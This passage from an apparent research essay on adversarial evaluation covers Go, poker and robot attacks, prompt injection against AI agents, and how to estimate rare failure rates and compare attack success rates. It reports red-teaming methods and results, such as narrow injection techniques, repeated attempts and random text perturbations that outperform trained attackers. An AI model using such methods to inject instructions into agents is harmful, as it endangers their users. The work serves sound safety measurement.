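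This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that matches involving very strong players are mostly transitive. A narrower version of the claim by Czarnecki and colleagues, that skill orders the strongest players among themselves, could still be true, because the cycle includes an attacker and an amateur who are both far below KataGo's level. But an evaluator cannot rely on this, since an attacker doesn't have to be good at the game.

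Later results suggest that once someone had found KataGo's weakness, an opponent could exploit it without the resources used to find it, including the attacker's free use of KataGo's network. The attack also beat other superhuman Go programs without any further training against them. Human experts then learned the strategy and consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Those experts were weaker than KataGo at ordinary Go, had no access to its network while playing, and used a negligible amount of computation.

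### When fewer options help the attacker

An attacker can also do better when it is allowed fewer actions. The inequality above rules this out for a perfect attacker, but it happened repeatedly with LBR, a poker attacker that looks only one move ahead. Lisý and Bowling ran LBR against five programs with several sets of permitted actions. The table gives its winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

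| Program under test | Fold or call only | 56 bet sizes in all four rounds | 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot | 522 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 | 407 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| Program that distinguishes all cards | −424 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

In the last column, LBR had to check or call throughout the first two rounds. Against all five programs, this version won more than the one that could choose freely in every round, and it won about eight times as much against the two Hyperboreans. A version that could never bet also won more than the free version against Hyperborean 2013. It was ahead against Hyperborean 2014 too, but the 95% intervals overlap, and it did worse against the other three programs.

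*Approximate exploitability* describes this pattern as counter-intuitive, since an attacker with more actions can make all the same choices as one with fewer. Lisý and Bowling explain it by LBR's greed, which is easiest to see against a player that always calls. Each player has 200 big blinds. The best response waits until all the cards are on the table, then bets everything if its chance of winning is above one half. It makes this bet in half of all hands, wins three quarters of those bets and loses one quarter, so its average profit is:

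½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand

LBR bets everything as soon as its chance of winning rises above one half, and later cards turn some of those hands into losing ones. It won 49 big blinds per hand when it had to wait two rounds before betting, but only 34 when it could bet in every round. Against programs that can fold, a large early bet also limits LBR's winnings, because the opponent folds before more money goes into the pot.

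The restriction helped by removing options that LBR tended to misuse. Comparing the two versions also gives a lower bound on the free version's search gap. Against Hyperborean 2013, the gap was at least 5,062 − 619, or about 4,440, with margins of error of 152 and 117 on the two results. An evaluator who ran only the free version would have reported that the program loses 0.6 big blinds per hand, when it can lose at least five.

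Limiting LBR's bet sizes produced a smaller reversal of the same kind. When LBR could bet only in the last two rounds, it won 4,020 from Slumbot with a choice of two bets, the size of the pot or all its chips, and 3,763 with a choice of 56 sizes. The 56 sizes don't include a bet of exactly the pot, but the closest are about 0.94 and 1.08 times the pot, and such a small difference seems unlikely to explain the result.

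Restricting an attacker also made it more successful in a test of a language model. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or web page, that an AI agent reads while working for its user. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a study of these attacks, cites a test from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in which an adaptive attacker targeted Gemini 3.8 Flash in a set of tool-use scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 40% of them. When it could use only one technique, called turn injection, it succeeded in 64% of the same scenarios.

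If both attackers had the same number of attempts, the general attacker's search gap was at least 24 percentage points. Damianakis and Psounis report a budget of 150 attempts for the 60% result but don't state the budget for the 36% result, so extra attempts could account for part of the difference. They interpret the difference as a sign that a general adaptive search does not exhaust each technique.

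Simple arithmetic makes that reading plausible. Suppose only one of 30 techniques works, and each attempt with it has a 1% chance of success. An attacker that uses all 150 of its attempts on that technique succeeds 78% of the time. An attacker that divides its attempts equally among the 30 techniques tries the right one five times and succeeds about 5% of the time. The narrow attacker does this well only because somebody picked the right technique for it.

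Damianakis and Psounis also compared two attackers with matching budgets. Both are versions of their system, AutoPI, which uses the same language model to write injections and to judge why they failed. The narrow version keeps reworking one known injection, while the broad version tries every kind of injection in a catalogue before refining the failures. Each version had up to 529 attempts per scenario against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, on two sets of test scenarios. On AgentDojo, the benchmark the starting injection was written for, the narrow version broke 67.0% of scenarios and the broad version 42.9%. On IPI Arena, the same starting injection broke none of the 41 scenarios when used unchanged. The narrow version broke 12 of them and the broad version 14, which is a slight difference, but the narrow version had clearly lost the large advantage it had on AgentDojo.

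Even on AgentDojo, where the broad search broke fewer scenarios than the narrow one, it broke roughly 34 that the narrow one missed, bringing their combined total to 70.6% of scenarios. The attacker with the lower total was therefore sometimes the more dangerous one against individual scenarios. The same thing happened on IPI Arena when Damianakis and Psounis compared the broad version of AutoPI with two rival attackers, PIMiner and CtH, both of which train before the attack. PIMiner broke 16 scenarios, CtH 15 and AutoPI 14, but AutoPI broke two that neither of the others did.

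More computation did not reliably make an attacker stronger either. On AgentDojo, the differences between methods mattered more than the amount of computation each one used. AutoPI's narrow version broke 68.2% of scenarios within a fixed computing budget that included any training. PIMiner broke 57.3% within the same budget, and only 65.4% when allowed to exceed it. CtH, which uses reinforcement learning, broke 84.1%.

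### Opponents who want something else

So far, every opponent has had the same aim as the trained attacker, but a real opponent may care about a different kind of harm. Even if â causes the highest possible harm on one measure, another attacker can still cause far more harm than â on another.

The Go attack is a small-scale example. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker to win, and recorded the margin of victory without optimising it. The attacker got the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by a hundred. That is sensible in Go, where the margin doesn't affect the result, but an AI system's failures can differ enormously in how much damage they do.

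An AI agent that handles payments might face two attacks. One makes the agent issue an improper $10 refund in 30% of episodes. The other empties a $100,000 account in 0.1% of episodes and otherwise does nothing.

| Measure | Small refunds | Emptied account |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 30% | 0.1% |
| Average loss per episode | $3 | $100 |
| Chance of losing over $50,000 | 0% | 0.1% |

An attacker rewarded for each success will learn to collect refunds. It will score far higher on the usual measure than an opponent pursuing the rarer failure, even though that opponent costs the owner about 33 times as much. Rewarding dollars lost instead would train the attacker toward the right goal, but the search would remain difficult. Even an attacker that had already found the second method would succeed with it only once in about 1,000 episodes, while the small refunds would steadily reinforce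 the first.

Outside zero-sum games, an opponent's skill can be an even poorer predictor of the damage it does. In a zero-sum game, an opponent who plays better also does more damage on average. Gleave and colleagues confined their experiments to such games, noting that in a cooperative activity like driving, even an optimal policy may be exploitable. A driver willing to wreck their own car needs very little skill to endanger the most careful self-driving system. Testing that system against an expert driver who wants to reach a destination would reveal almost nothing about the danger.

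Different aims can also make an opponent less dangerous. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that their attacker knows the user's task and can try hundreds of times, whereas real attackers rarely know so much and risk being caught each time they fail. An opponent who wants to stay hidden may give up long before reaching the success rate measured in the test.

### Where weaker opponents usually do less

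If success means breaking a scenario within a set number of attempts, giving the same attacker fewer attempts can never raise its success rate, because every scenario broken within 50 attempts is also broken within 100. This holds regardless of the attacker's skill. An evaluator can therefore treat the success rate at 100 attempts as an upper limit for the same attacker with fewer attempts.

The order is also a fair approximation for opponents that use similar methods and differ mainly in how well they carry them out. Wang and colleagues' first Go attacker had learned to beat KataGo playing without search. Against a KataGo that searched eight positions per move, it won 15% of games when it predicted KataGo's replies from the raw network, and 88% when it simulated KataGo's search in full, which took much more computation. LBR shows a similar pattern when its greedy play is limited by letting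 it act freely only in the last two rounds. Under that limit, it won 1,006 from Hyperborean 2013 when it could only fold or call, 4,040 when it could also make the two simplest bets, and 5,062 with all 56 bet sizes.

Attackers that adapt to a defence also tend to do better than those that do not, but not always. SecurityWeek reported that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases. Adaptation is therefore worthwhile, but it does not make non-adaptive results redundant.

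General skill predicts results well among players who are simply trying to play well. The Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and KataGo beat ELF OpenGo. Playing badly does not usually help an opponent by itself. Gleave and colleagues also tested blockers and sumo wrestlers that moved at random or not at all, and these won less than 1% of their games, though such opponents won as many as 30% to 50% in a penalty shoot-out. The blocker that lay on the ground and the Go attackers were dangerous because someone had optimised them against a particular system. A good result against a strong general opponent is therefore more reassuring about opponents who encounter the system by chance than about those who search for its faults.

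## When does a failure rate measured against one attacker carry over to others?

After testing a system against one attacker, an evaluator will often want to know how a different attacker would have done. Sometimes the records of the first test are enough to work this out without training and running the second attacker.

Suppose the system fails in 20 of 1,000 episodes against the trained attacker, â. That 2% is an average over the situations â created. The system may be safe in most of those situations and fail every time in a few. Another attacker, b, may create the same situations in different proportions, or situations that never came up in the test.

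Let h be the complete record of an episode, meaning everything that the attacker, the system and the environment did, in order. Let P_â(h) be the chance that â produces that record, and let F(h) be 1 if the record contains a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate against â is:

p(â) = Σ P_â(h) × F(h)

The sum runs over every possible record. If the evaluator keeps the same definition of failure, F is the same for every attacker, so p(â) and p(b) can differ only because the two attackers produce records with different probabilities.

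### How far apart two rates can be

The total variation distance between two attackers is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. It equals half the sum of |P_â(h) − P_b(h)| over all records. "The system fails" is one such event, so:

|p(â) − p(b)| ≤ distance between P_â and P_b

If the distance between â and b is 0.03 and the system fails 2% of the time against â, it fails at most 5% of the time against b. The evaluator doesn't need to know anything about the system's faults to use this bound. It works for attackers that are nearly identical, such as two versions of one program with slightly different settings. But small differences add up over an episode. If two attackers' choices are 0.01 apart at every step, the distance can reach about 0.4 after 50 steps.

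The bound barely limits the failure rate when attackers behave very differently. Suppose each attacker chooses between two actions at every step, and â takes the second one 10% of the time while b takes it 90% of the time. The distance between them is 0.8 after one step and 0.98 after five. If the measured failure rate for â is 2% over five steps, the bound allows any rate from 0 to 100% for b.

Two attackers that write text but never use the same wording are at distance 1, the maximum, even if the system reacts to both the same way. An evaluator could group messages by meaning and treat each group as one action, but this is valid only if the system is equally likely to fail for every wording in the group. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even innocent rewording of a query can change the probability of a harmful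 answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Reweighting the test episodes

A more precise method uses the episodes themselves. At step t, let hₜ be the record so far, xₜ the attacker's action, yₜ the system's response and zₜ what the environment does next. The probability of a whole record is a product over the steps:

P_â(h) = Πₜ â(xₜ | hₜ) × π(yₜ | hₜ, xₜ) × E(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

Here π gives the frozen system's probabilities and E the environment's. The formula for b is the same except that b(xₜ | hₜ) replaces â(xₜ | hₜ). Dividing one by the other cancels π and E, which leaves only the attackers' own choices:

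w(h) = P_b(h) / P_â(h) = Πₜ b(xₜ | hₜ) / â(xₜ | hₜ)

To estimate p(b), the evaluator multiplies each failure by its weight w(h) and averages over all of â's episodes. This method, called importance weighting, is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would be right on average over many repetitions of the test. The evaluator needs to know how likely each attacker was to take each action, but not how the system works.

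The method works only if the tested attacker, â, has some chance of taking each action that the other attacker, b, might take. If b can cause a failure through an action that â never takes, that failure will not appear in the data, and reweighting cannot add it. The estimate will then be too low, and the error cannot be detected from the data.

Weighting works well when the attackers differ in one choice per episode. If â opens with a certain kind of request in 10% of episodes and b in 30%, the weights are 3 for those episodes and 0.78 for the rest. The same 1,000 episodes then give a reasonable estimate for each attacker.

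The weights can become very large over several steps. In the earlier example, â chooses the second action 10% of the time and b chooses it 90% of the time. Suppose the system fails only when the attacker chooses that action five times in a row, which â does once in 100,000 episodes and b does in 59% of them. The ratio is 9 at each step, so the weight after five steps is 9⁵, or 59,049.

The arithmetic is correct, since 59,049 × 0.00001 is 0.59. But a test of 1,000 episodes has a 99% chance of containing no such failure, and the estimate for b is then zero. If the test contains one, the estimate is 59,049 divided by 1,000, a failure rate of 5,905%. Running 100 episodes directly against b would give an estimate as precise as running about 14 million against â.

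Language makes this worse, because the probability of a message is itself a product over its tokens. If b is on average only 1.1 times as likely as â to write each token, the weight of a 100-token message is about 13,800. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same build-up in the weights used to estimate rare failures of language models. It also points out that moderate weights in a sample don't prove that the estimate is sound. The sampling method rarely produces the episodes with the largest weights, so a sample can look stable because it has missed them.

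### No failures in 300 attacks

Suppose a system survives 300 independent attacks by one attacker. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of surviving all 300 would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is just under 1%. The evaluator can therefore report a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1% on the failure rate. That limit applies to this attacker as it behaved in the test, including how often it tried each method.

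Suppose the attacker knows one trick that always works, uses it once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise never succeeds. Its true success rate is 0.1%, so the upper limit is correct. But there is a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) that 300 attempts never include the trick, and an opponent who always uses it succeeds every time.

If b is at most M times as likely as â to produce any record that contains a failure, then p(b) ≤ M × p(â). Here M is 1,000, and 1,000 × 1% is more than 100%, so the bound doesn't limit p(b). To show that b succeeds at most 5% of the time, the evaluator would need an upper limit of 0.005% on p(â), which takes about 60,000 attacks without a failure. If â never uses the trick, M is infinite, and no number of attacks can make up for the missing technique.

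Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) describes a case in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. If those attempts were independent and came from a stable group of attackers, the upper limit on that group's success rate would be about 0.05% per attempt. Willison still advises against deploying a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

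### What repeated attempts add

Real attackers can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Published results show that putting a measured single-attempt rate into this formula can give a badly wrong estimate.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives comparable figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

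| System | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | 100% |

The formula's estimate is too high each time because some scenarios are easier to break than others. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every scenario breaks on 5% of attempts, so ten attempts would break 40% of them. It could also mean that 5% of scenarios always break and the rest never do, so ten attempts would still break only 5%. Most systems are somewhere in between. If attempts are independent, variation between scenarios can only make the true rate lower than the estimate. An attacker that learns from its failures may exceed the estimate, because its attempts are not independent.

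Applying the formula to each scenario separately and then averaging avoids this mistake but introduces the opposite one. If an attack succeeds in a scenario once in 500 attempts on average, 100 attempts have an 82% chance of producing no success. In that case, the evaluator would enter a rate of zero and predict that 1,000 attempts would also fail, although the true chance of at least one success is 86%.

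Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this error in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They ran three attack methods against two language models on 159 harmful requests and used two automated judges to decide what counted as success. When the scenario-by-scenario formula was used to predict success within 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request, it was off by 12.04 percentage points on average. Its predictions were all too low except one, which was exactly right in a case where the success rate had reached 100%.

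Their own method, SABER, was off by 1.66 points. It assumes that the success chances of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and fits the curve to the counts of successes. A request with no successes then counts as evidence of a low chance instead of a zero chance. If R(n) is the measured success rate within n attempts, the prediction for a larger number N is:

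R(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − R(n)] × (n / N)^α

The fitted number α is small when many requests are nearly immune, and success then grows slowly. One passage in the paper reverses this relationship, but the formula is clear. The Opus 4.5 results at 10 and 100 attempts correspond to an α of about 0.25. If the same law held, 1,000 attempts would succeed in about 79% of scenarios. SABER's largest error was an underestimate of about six points.

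The number of attempts can also change which attacker looks stronger. Feng and colleagues found that, on a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters and capitalisation worked less well than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attacks. By 15 attempts, the random method had overtaken it. Within 1,000 attempts, the random method succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%, according to one of the judges. An evaluator who chose the attacker with the best single-attempt score would have chosen ADV-LLM, the weaker of the two over many attempts.

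### Finding rare failures and estimating their rate

Trained attackers and importance weighting work best together when the goal is to estimate how often a system will fail in ordinary use. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) combined them to test a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing. The attacker could choose only starting conditions that could arise naturally, such as the shape of the track.

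A well-trained system hardly ever fails, so the attacker has almost nothing to learn from. The typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues therefore used the system's training history, since earlier versions had failed much more often. They trained a neural network on those records to predict the chance of failure from each starting condition. To search for failures, they drew many natural starting conditions, ran the system on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

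This search found a failure of the humanoid in a median of 33 episodes. Random testing needed about 3,100 times as many. For the car, the search took 5 episodes instead of about 1,000, a median improvement of 198-fold. The humanoid search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, while random testing would have taken 77 hours. A simpler method, which replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, sometimes found no failures because the humanoid had learned to handle those cases, though it still had other weaknesses.

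A failure found this way doesn't show how common failures are, because the search is designed to pick the hardest conditions. To estimate the natural rate, Uesato and colleagues sampled each starting condition in proportion to its natural probability times the square root of its predicted risk. If the network predicts that one track is 100 times riskier than another equally common one, the system drives it ten times as often, and each crash there counts a tenth as much toward the estimate. For the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. For the car, it needed 750 episodes, while random testing needed 11,000.

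The weights stay manageable because the attacker makes only one choice, at the start of each episode, so each weight is a single ratio instead of a long product of ratios. As long as the predictor gives every dangerous starting condition some chance of selection, its errors affect only the precision of the estimate. If it gives a few of them far too little chance, a limited test will usually miss them and the estimate will usually be too low. The approach also depends on the finished system failing in ways similar to its earlier failures.

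Some language-model attackers are trained to find likely failures but not to estimate how often those failures occur. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) rewarded an attacker both for producing unsafe text and for writing prompts to which the model under test assigned high probability. The attacker triggered unsafe text 22% to 75.8% of the time, depending on the model. Those prompts are more relevant to ordinary use than strings of nonsense, but the percentages are the attacker's success rates. Nobody has reweighted them by how often such prompts occur in real conversations.

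### Extrapolating rare failures of language models

Language models handle so many requests that very rare failures matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen 2,500 times daily.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small samples. Their method measures each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be above zero even when every answer so far has been harmless, and the team could often calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to a specific harmful answer. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten queries with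 the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that these scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they extend the line to predict scores for larger numbers of queries.

Researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, though 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample.

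Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same source as the sample and that attackers don't adapt, so their forecasts extend one attacker's results to more queries, not to another attacker. They did compare two attackers, a cheap model and an expensive one, but they sampled from both. They used the forecasts to choose which model would find the more dangerous query for the same money, and they chose correctly 63% of the time. Always picking the more common winner would have been right 54% of the time. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the choice based on the forecasts was right 79% of the time.

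Other researchers hold the request fixed and estimate how often the model's own randomness leads to a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests, using no special attack. When the model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

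Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by altering the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weighting those answers by how likely the original model was to give them. This is importance weighting in which the system changes and the attacker stays the same. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

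Yang and colleagues instead trained a modified copy of the model and tested this method on events as rare as one in a billion. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they needed only 128 samples per estimate after training the copy. But for events rarer than one in ten million, 5% of the estimates for a typical event were off by a factor of more than about 16.

Liu and colleagues sample from the original model instead of a modified copy. They start many answers and give each one an equal weight, which is its share of the total probability. At intervals, they group the unfinished answers by signs inside the model of how each one is likely to turn out, then copy those in the rare groups and drop some from the crowded ones. Copies split the weight of the answer they came from, so if an answer with a weight of 0.01 is turned into ten copies, each gets 0.001. The estimated failure rate is the total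 weight of the harmful finished answers. It is unbiased even if the grouping is poor, and it can never exceed 100%, unlike the estimate of 5,905% in the earlier example.

Searching over prompts is less dependable for the rarest events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) reports that such searches often find no prompt that triggers the event, which results in an estimated probability of zero.

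### When two success rates measure the same thing

Evaluators also compare attack success rates from different papers, which may use different attackers, prompts and judges. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The quantities the two rates are meant to measure must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must measure its quantity validly. Defining the quantity means stating what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker pursues, the conditions it works under, and how the results of several attempts combine into one score.

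Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89% and an established attack, GCG, had 31%. Generation Exploitation had 392 attempts per request, using different sampling settings, and counted as successful if its best answer was harmful. GCG had one attempt per request. If a request yields a harmful answer 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one in 392 attempts is 98%, so the two success rates could differ greatly even if neither method were better. They compare this to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

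Repetition alone can match a sophisticated attack. In one test, 160 unaltered requests were each sent to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times with very random sampling, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of the same requests and model, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88%, and most scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different judges, but a new attack should at least beat repetition with the same number of attempts.

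Some of those requests were also poor tests of safety. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity and considered one a clear violation, seven borderline and two acceptable. A high attack success rate on such requests may only mean that the model is helpful.

The setting matters as much as the requests, so no single number is a model's failure rate. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker, but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material that the model reads through its tools. VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 differ even more between settings. Attacks through a graphical interface succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases, while all 200 attempts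 failed in a restricted coding environment.

Even with identical attacks and settings, the judge can create a difference that isn't there. If a judge catches a share c of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, a true success rate p appears as:

measured rate = c × p + f × (1 − p)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail 50% of the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of harmless answers for the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second.

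False alarms distort a measured failure rate most when failures are rare. If the true rate is 0.1%, a judge that catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will produce a measured rate of about 1.1%, eleven times too high. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which covers hundreds of thousands of attempts against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, therefore includes a second, independent judgement of every apparent success. That removes false alarms but cannot find successes that the first judge missed. To estimate how many it missed, an evaluator also has to check a random sample of the attacks it marked as unsuccessful.

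## Does a failed attack show a strong system or a badly trained attacker?

An evaluator can count a system's failures accurately over thousands of attempts and still not know why the count is low. The system may have few weaknesses, or the attacker may have learned badly. Sun and colleagues found a clear case of bad learning in the Atari game RoadRunner. The player they attacked had no defence and averaged 46,278 points without interference. Random noise in the image lowered its score to 44,725, and the learned attack SA-RL lowered it to 43,615. PA-AD, trained for the same number of steps and held to the same limit on image changes, lowered it to zero.

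An evaluator who used only SA-RL would have reported that an attacker lowers this player's score by 6%. The evaluator could not have seen from SA-RL's theory that this attacker was weak. In theory, every perfect solution of the training objective is a strongest attacker, but the training came nowhere near a solution.

Researchers who test image classifiers met this problem years earlier. Most attacks on a classifier follow its gradient, which shows how each small change to a pixel would change the output. Some designers added random or abrupt steps that made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the weakness in place, which researchers call gradient masking. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published defences and found that seven relied on it. They worked around the masked gradients and broke six of the seven completely and the other in part.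 In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. One of the four uses no gradients, and an image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. They ran the suite on more than 50 published models, and all but one were less accurate than their designers had reported, often by over ten percentage points. A fixed suite stops evaluators from choosing a weak attack, but it isn't adapted to the defence under test.

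A related fault spread through the code that researchers use to train robots. A defence called SA-Reg teaches a robot to act the same way on true and false sensor readings, so training includes a search for the false reading that changes the robot's action most. The search starts at the true reading, where the change in action and its gradient are both zero, so it cannot move without random noise. Andam and colleagues found that a mistake in the original code made this noise far too small early in training, and that later projects built on that code inherited the mistake. They also found that a different search method estimated the largest change better in one step than the noisy search did in ten.

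### Three defences for KataGo

The Go program KataGo is a harder test of the search premise because it plays far better than any person and its developers have tried to fix a known fault. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences against an attack that lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the ring. They expected Go to favour the defender because an attacker can only make legal moves, a program doesn't have to give up ordinary strength to resist attacks, and people can easily teach a beginner to handle this attack.

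The results depend on how much KataGo searches before each move. It explores possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the work from the research institute FAR.AI, describes the visit count as the number of moves KataGo evaluates during this search. KataGo's December 2023 version is already superhuman at 64 visits. Tseng and colleagues tested it at up to 65,536 visits, while their attackers always used 600.

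KataGo's developers built the first defence. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, began from board positions that resembled the attack. Tseng and colleagues built the second defence by running nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round they trained KataGo on a mixture of 82% ordinary self-play and 18% games against the latest attacker, then trained that attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third defence, they trained a new program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network instead combines information from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's lead developer had suggested that this might cause it to misjudge very large groups.

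Each defended program did very well against an existing attacker and badly against a new one. Every new attacker in the table started as a copy of an earlier one, and the last column gives its additional training in GPU-days (days on one V100 graphics processor).

| Program under test | Existing attacker's wins | New attacker's wins | Extra training (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits | 1,098 |
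| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits | 293 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | about 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits | 1,005 |
| Vision transformer program | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 409 |

More search usually helps the program under test, so the new attackers in the last two rows won more often under harder conditions.

The May 2024 version gives the cleanest comparison because both attackers faced the same amount of search. A few months earlier, KataGo's developer had added positions from two recent attacks to the practice games. One of those attackers had won 65% of its games against the December version but won only 3% against the May version. The other had won 91% at 512 visits but won none of 200 games against the May version, which puts a 95% upper limit of about 1.5% on its win rate. That limit holds for that attacker, but another one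 won three quarters of its games at eight times as many visits.

The attacker that fell to zero used a trick unrelated to rings, which KataGo's training on ring positions had not prepared it for. The attacker arranged the board so that KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. A group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead then survived.

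Tseng and colleagues report that retraining raised the old attacker's win rate against the first defence from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the defence's compute. They do not give the visit count for the 92%, and the count makes a large difference. The new attacker in the first row of the table won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits but 27% at 65,536. The one in the second row won 75% at the lower count and 56% at the higher.

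### Two failed attacks that agreed

Tseng and colleagues also tested the program from the ninth round against two attackers that had never played its earlier versions. The first won 81% of its games at 512 visits and was trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the program. The second, which passes for its first few moves, won 91%. At 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5%, respectively.

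The attacker from the ninth round won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, so both of the failed attackers had a search gap of more than 50 percentage points at 4,096 visits. An evaluator who had seen only the two failures could reasonably have taken them as independent evidence that the program is safe at that setting, because the attackers had started from different points and learned different versions of the ring attack, and more training had stopped helping either one.

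The successful attacker had used 7,337 GPU-days of training, including the training it inherited, compared with 1,401 and 2,434 for the other two. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the extra compute may explain the difference, but they also suspect that an attacker's success depends on its starting point, the order of its opponents, and luck. None of the three attackers had trained against an opponent using more than 512 visits, so the successful one's strategy happened to keep working when KataGo searched further.

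No simple rule about starting points fits all the results. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version and the one that opens by passing both started from attackers that could already beat a strong KataGo. Each then trained against a single version of its target, whose search increased in large steps, but only the attacker that beat the May 2024 version did well at high visit counts.

The results of two attackers against the December 2023 version also suggest that luck matters. The first had trained for 1,098 GPU-days against that version and its recent predecessors. The second had trained for only 293 GPU-days, against the May 2024 version. Yet at 65,536 visits, the second won 35% of its games against the December version, while the first won 27%. Tseng and colleagues guess that the first attacker had settled by chance on a narrow form of the ring attack that was hard to improve.

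### How an attacker gets stuck

During the nine rounds, the programs from rounds five, six and eight looked much safer than the others. The attackers trained against them did especially badly when the program used 16 or more visits. A developer who stopped after any of these rounds could have published a reassuring result.

The ninth-round attacker later beat all three of those programs, even at 4,096 visits, so they were vulnerable. This doesn't explain why the earlier attackers failed. Tseng and colleagues think those attackers were probably stuck in local minima, meaning they had settled on the first trick that partly worked, and every small change made it worse. Too little training may also explain the failures in rounds six and eight, where the attackers trained for only about 300 GPU-days each. That explanation is less convincing for round five, where the attacker trained for 862. Tseng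 and colleagues also allow that the three programs may have been harder to exploit, but only in the sense that finding an attack took longer.

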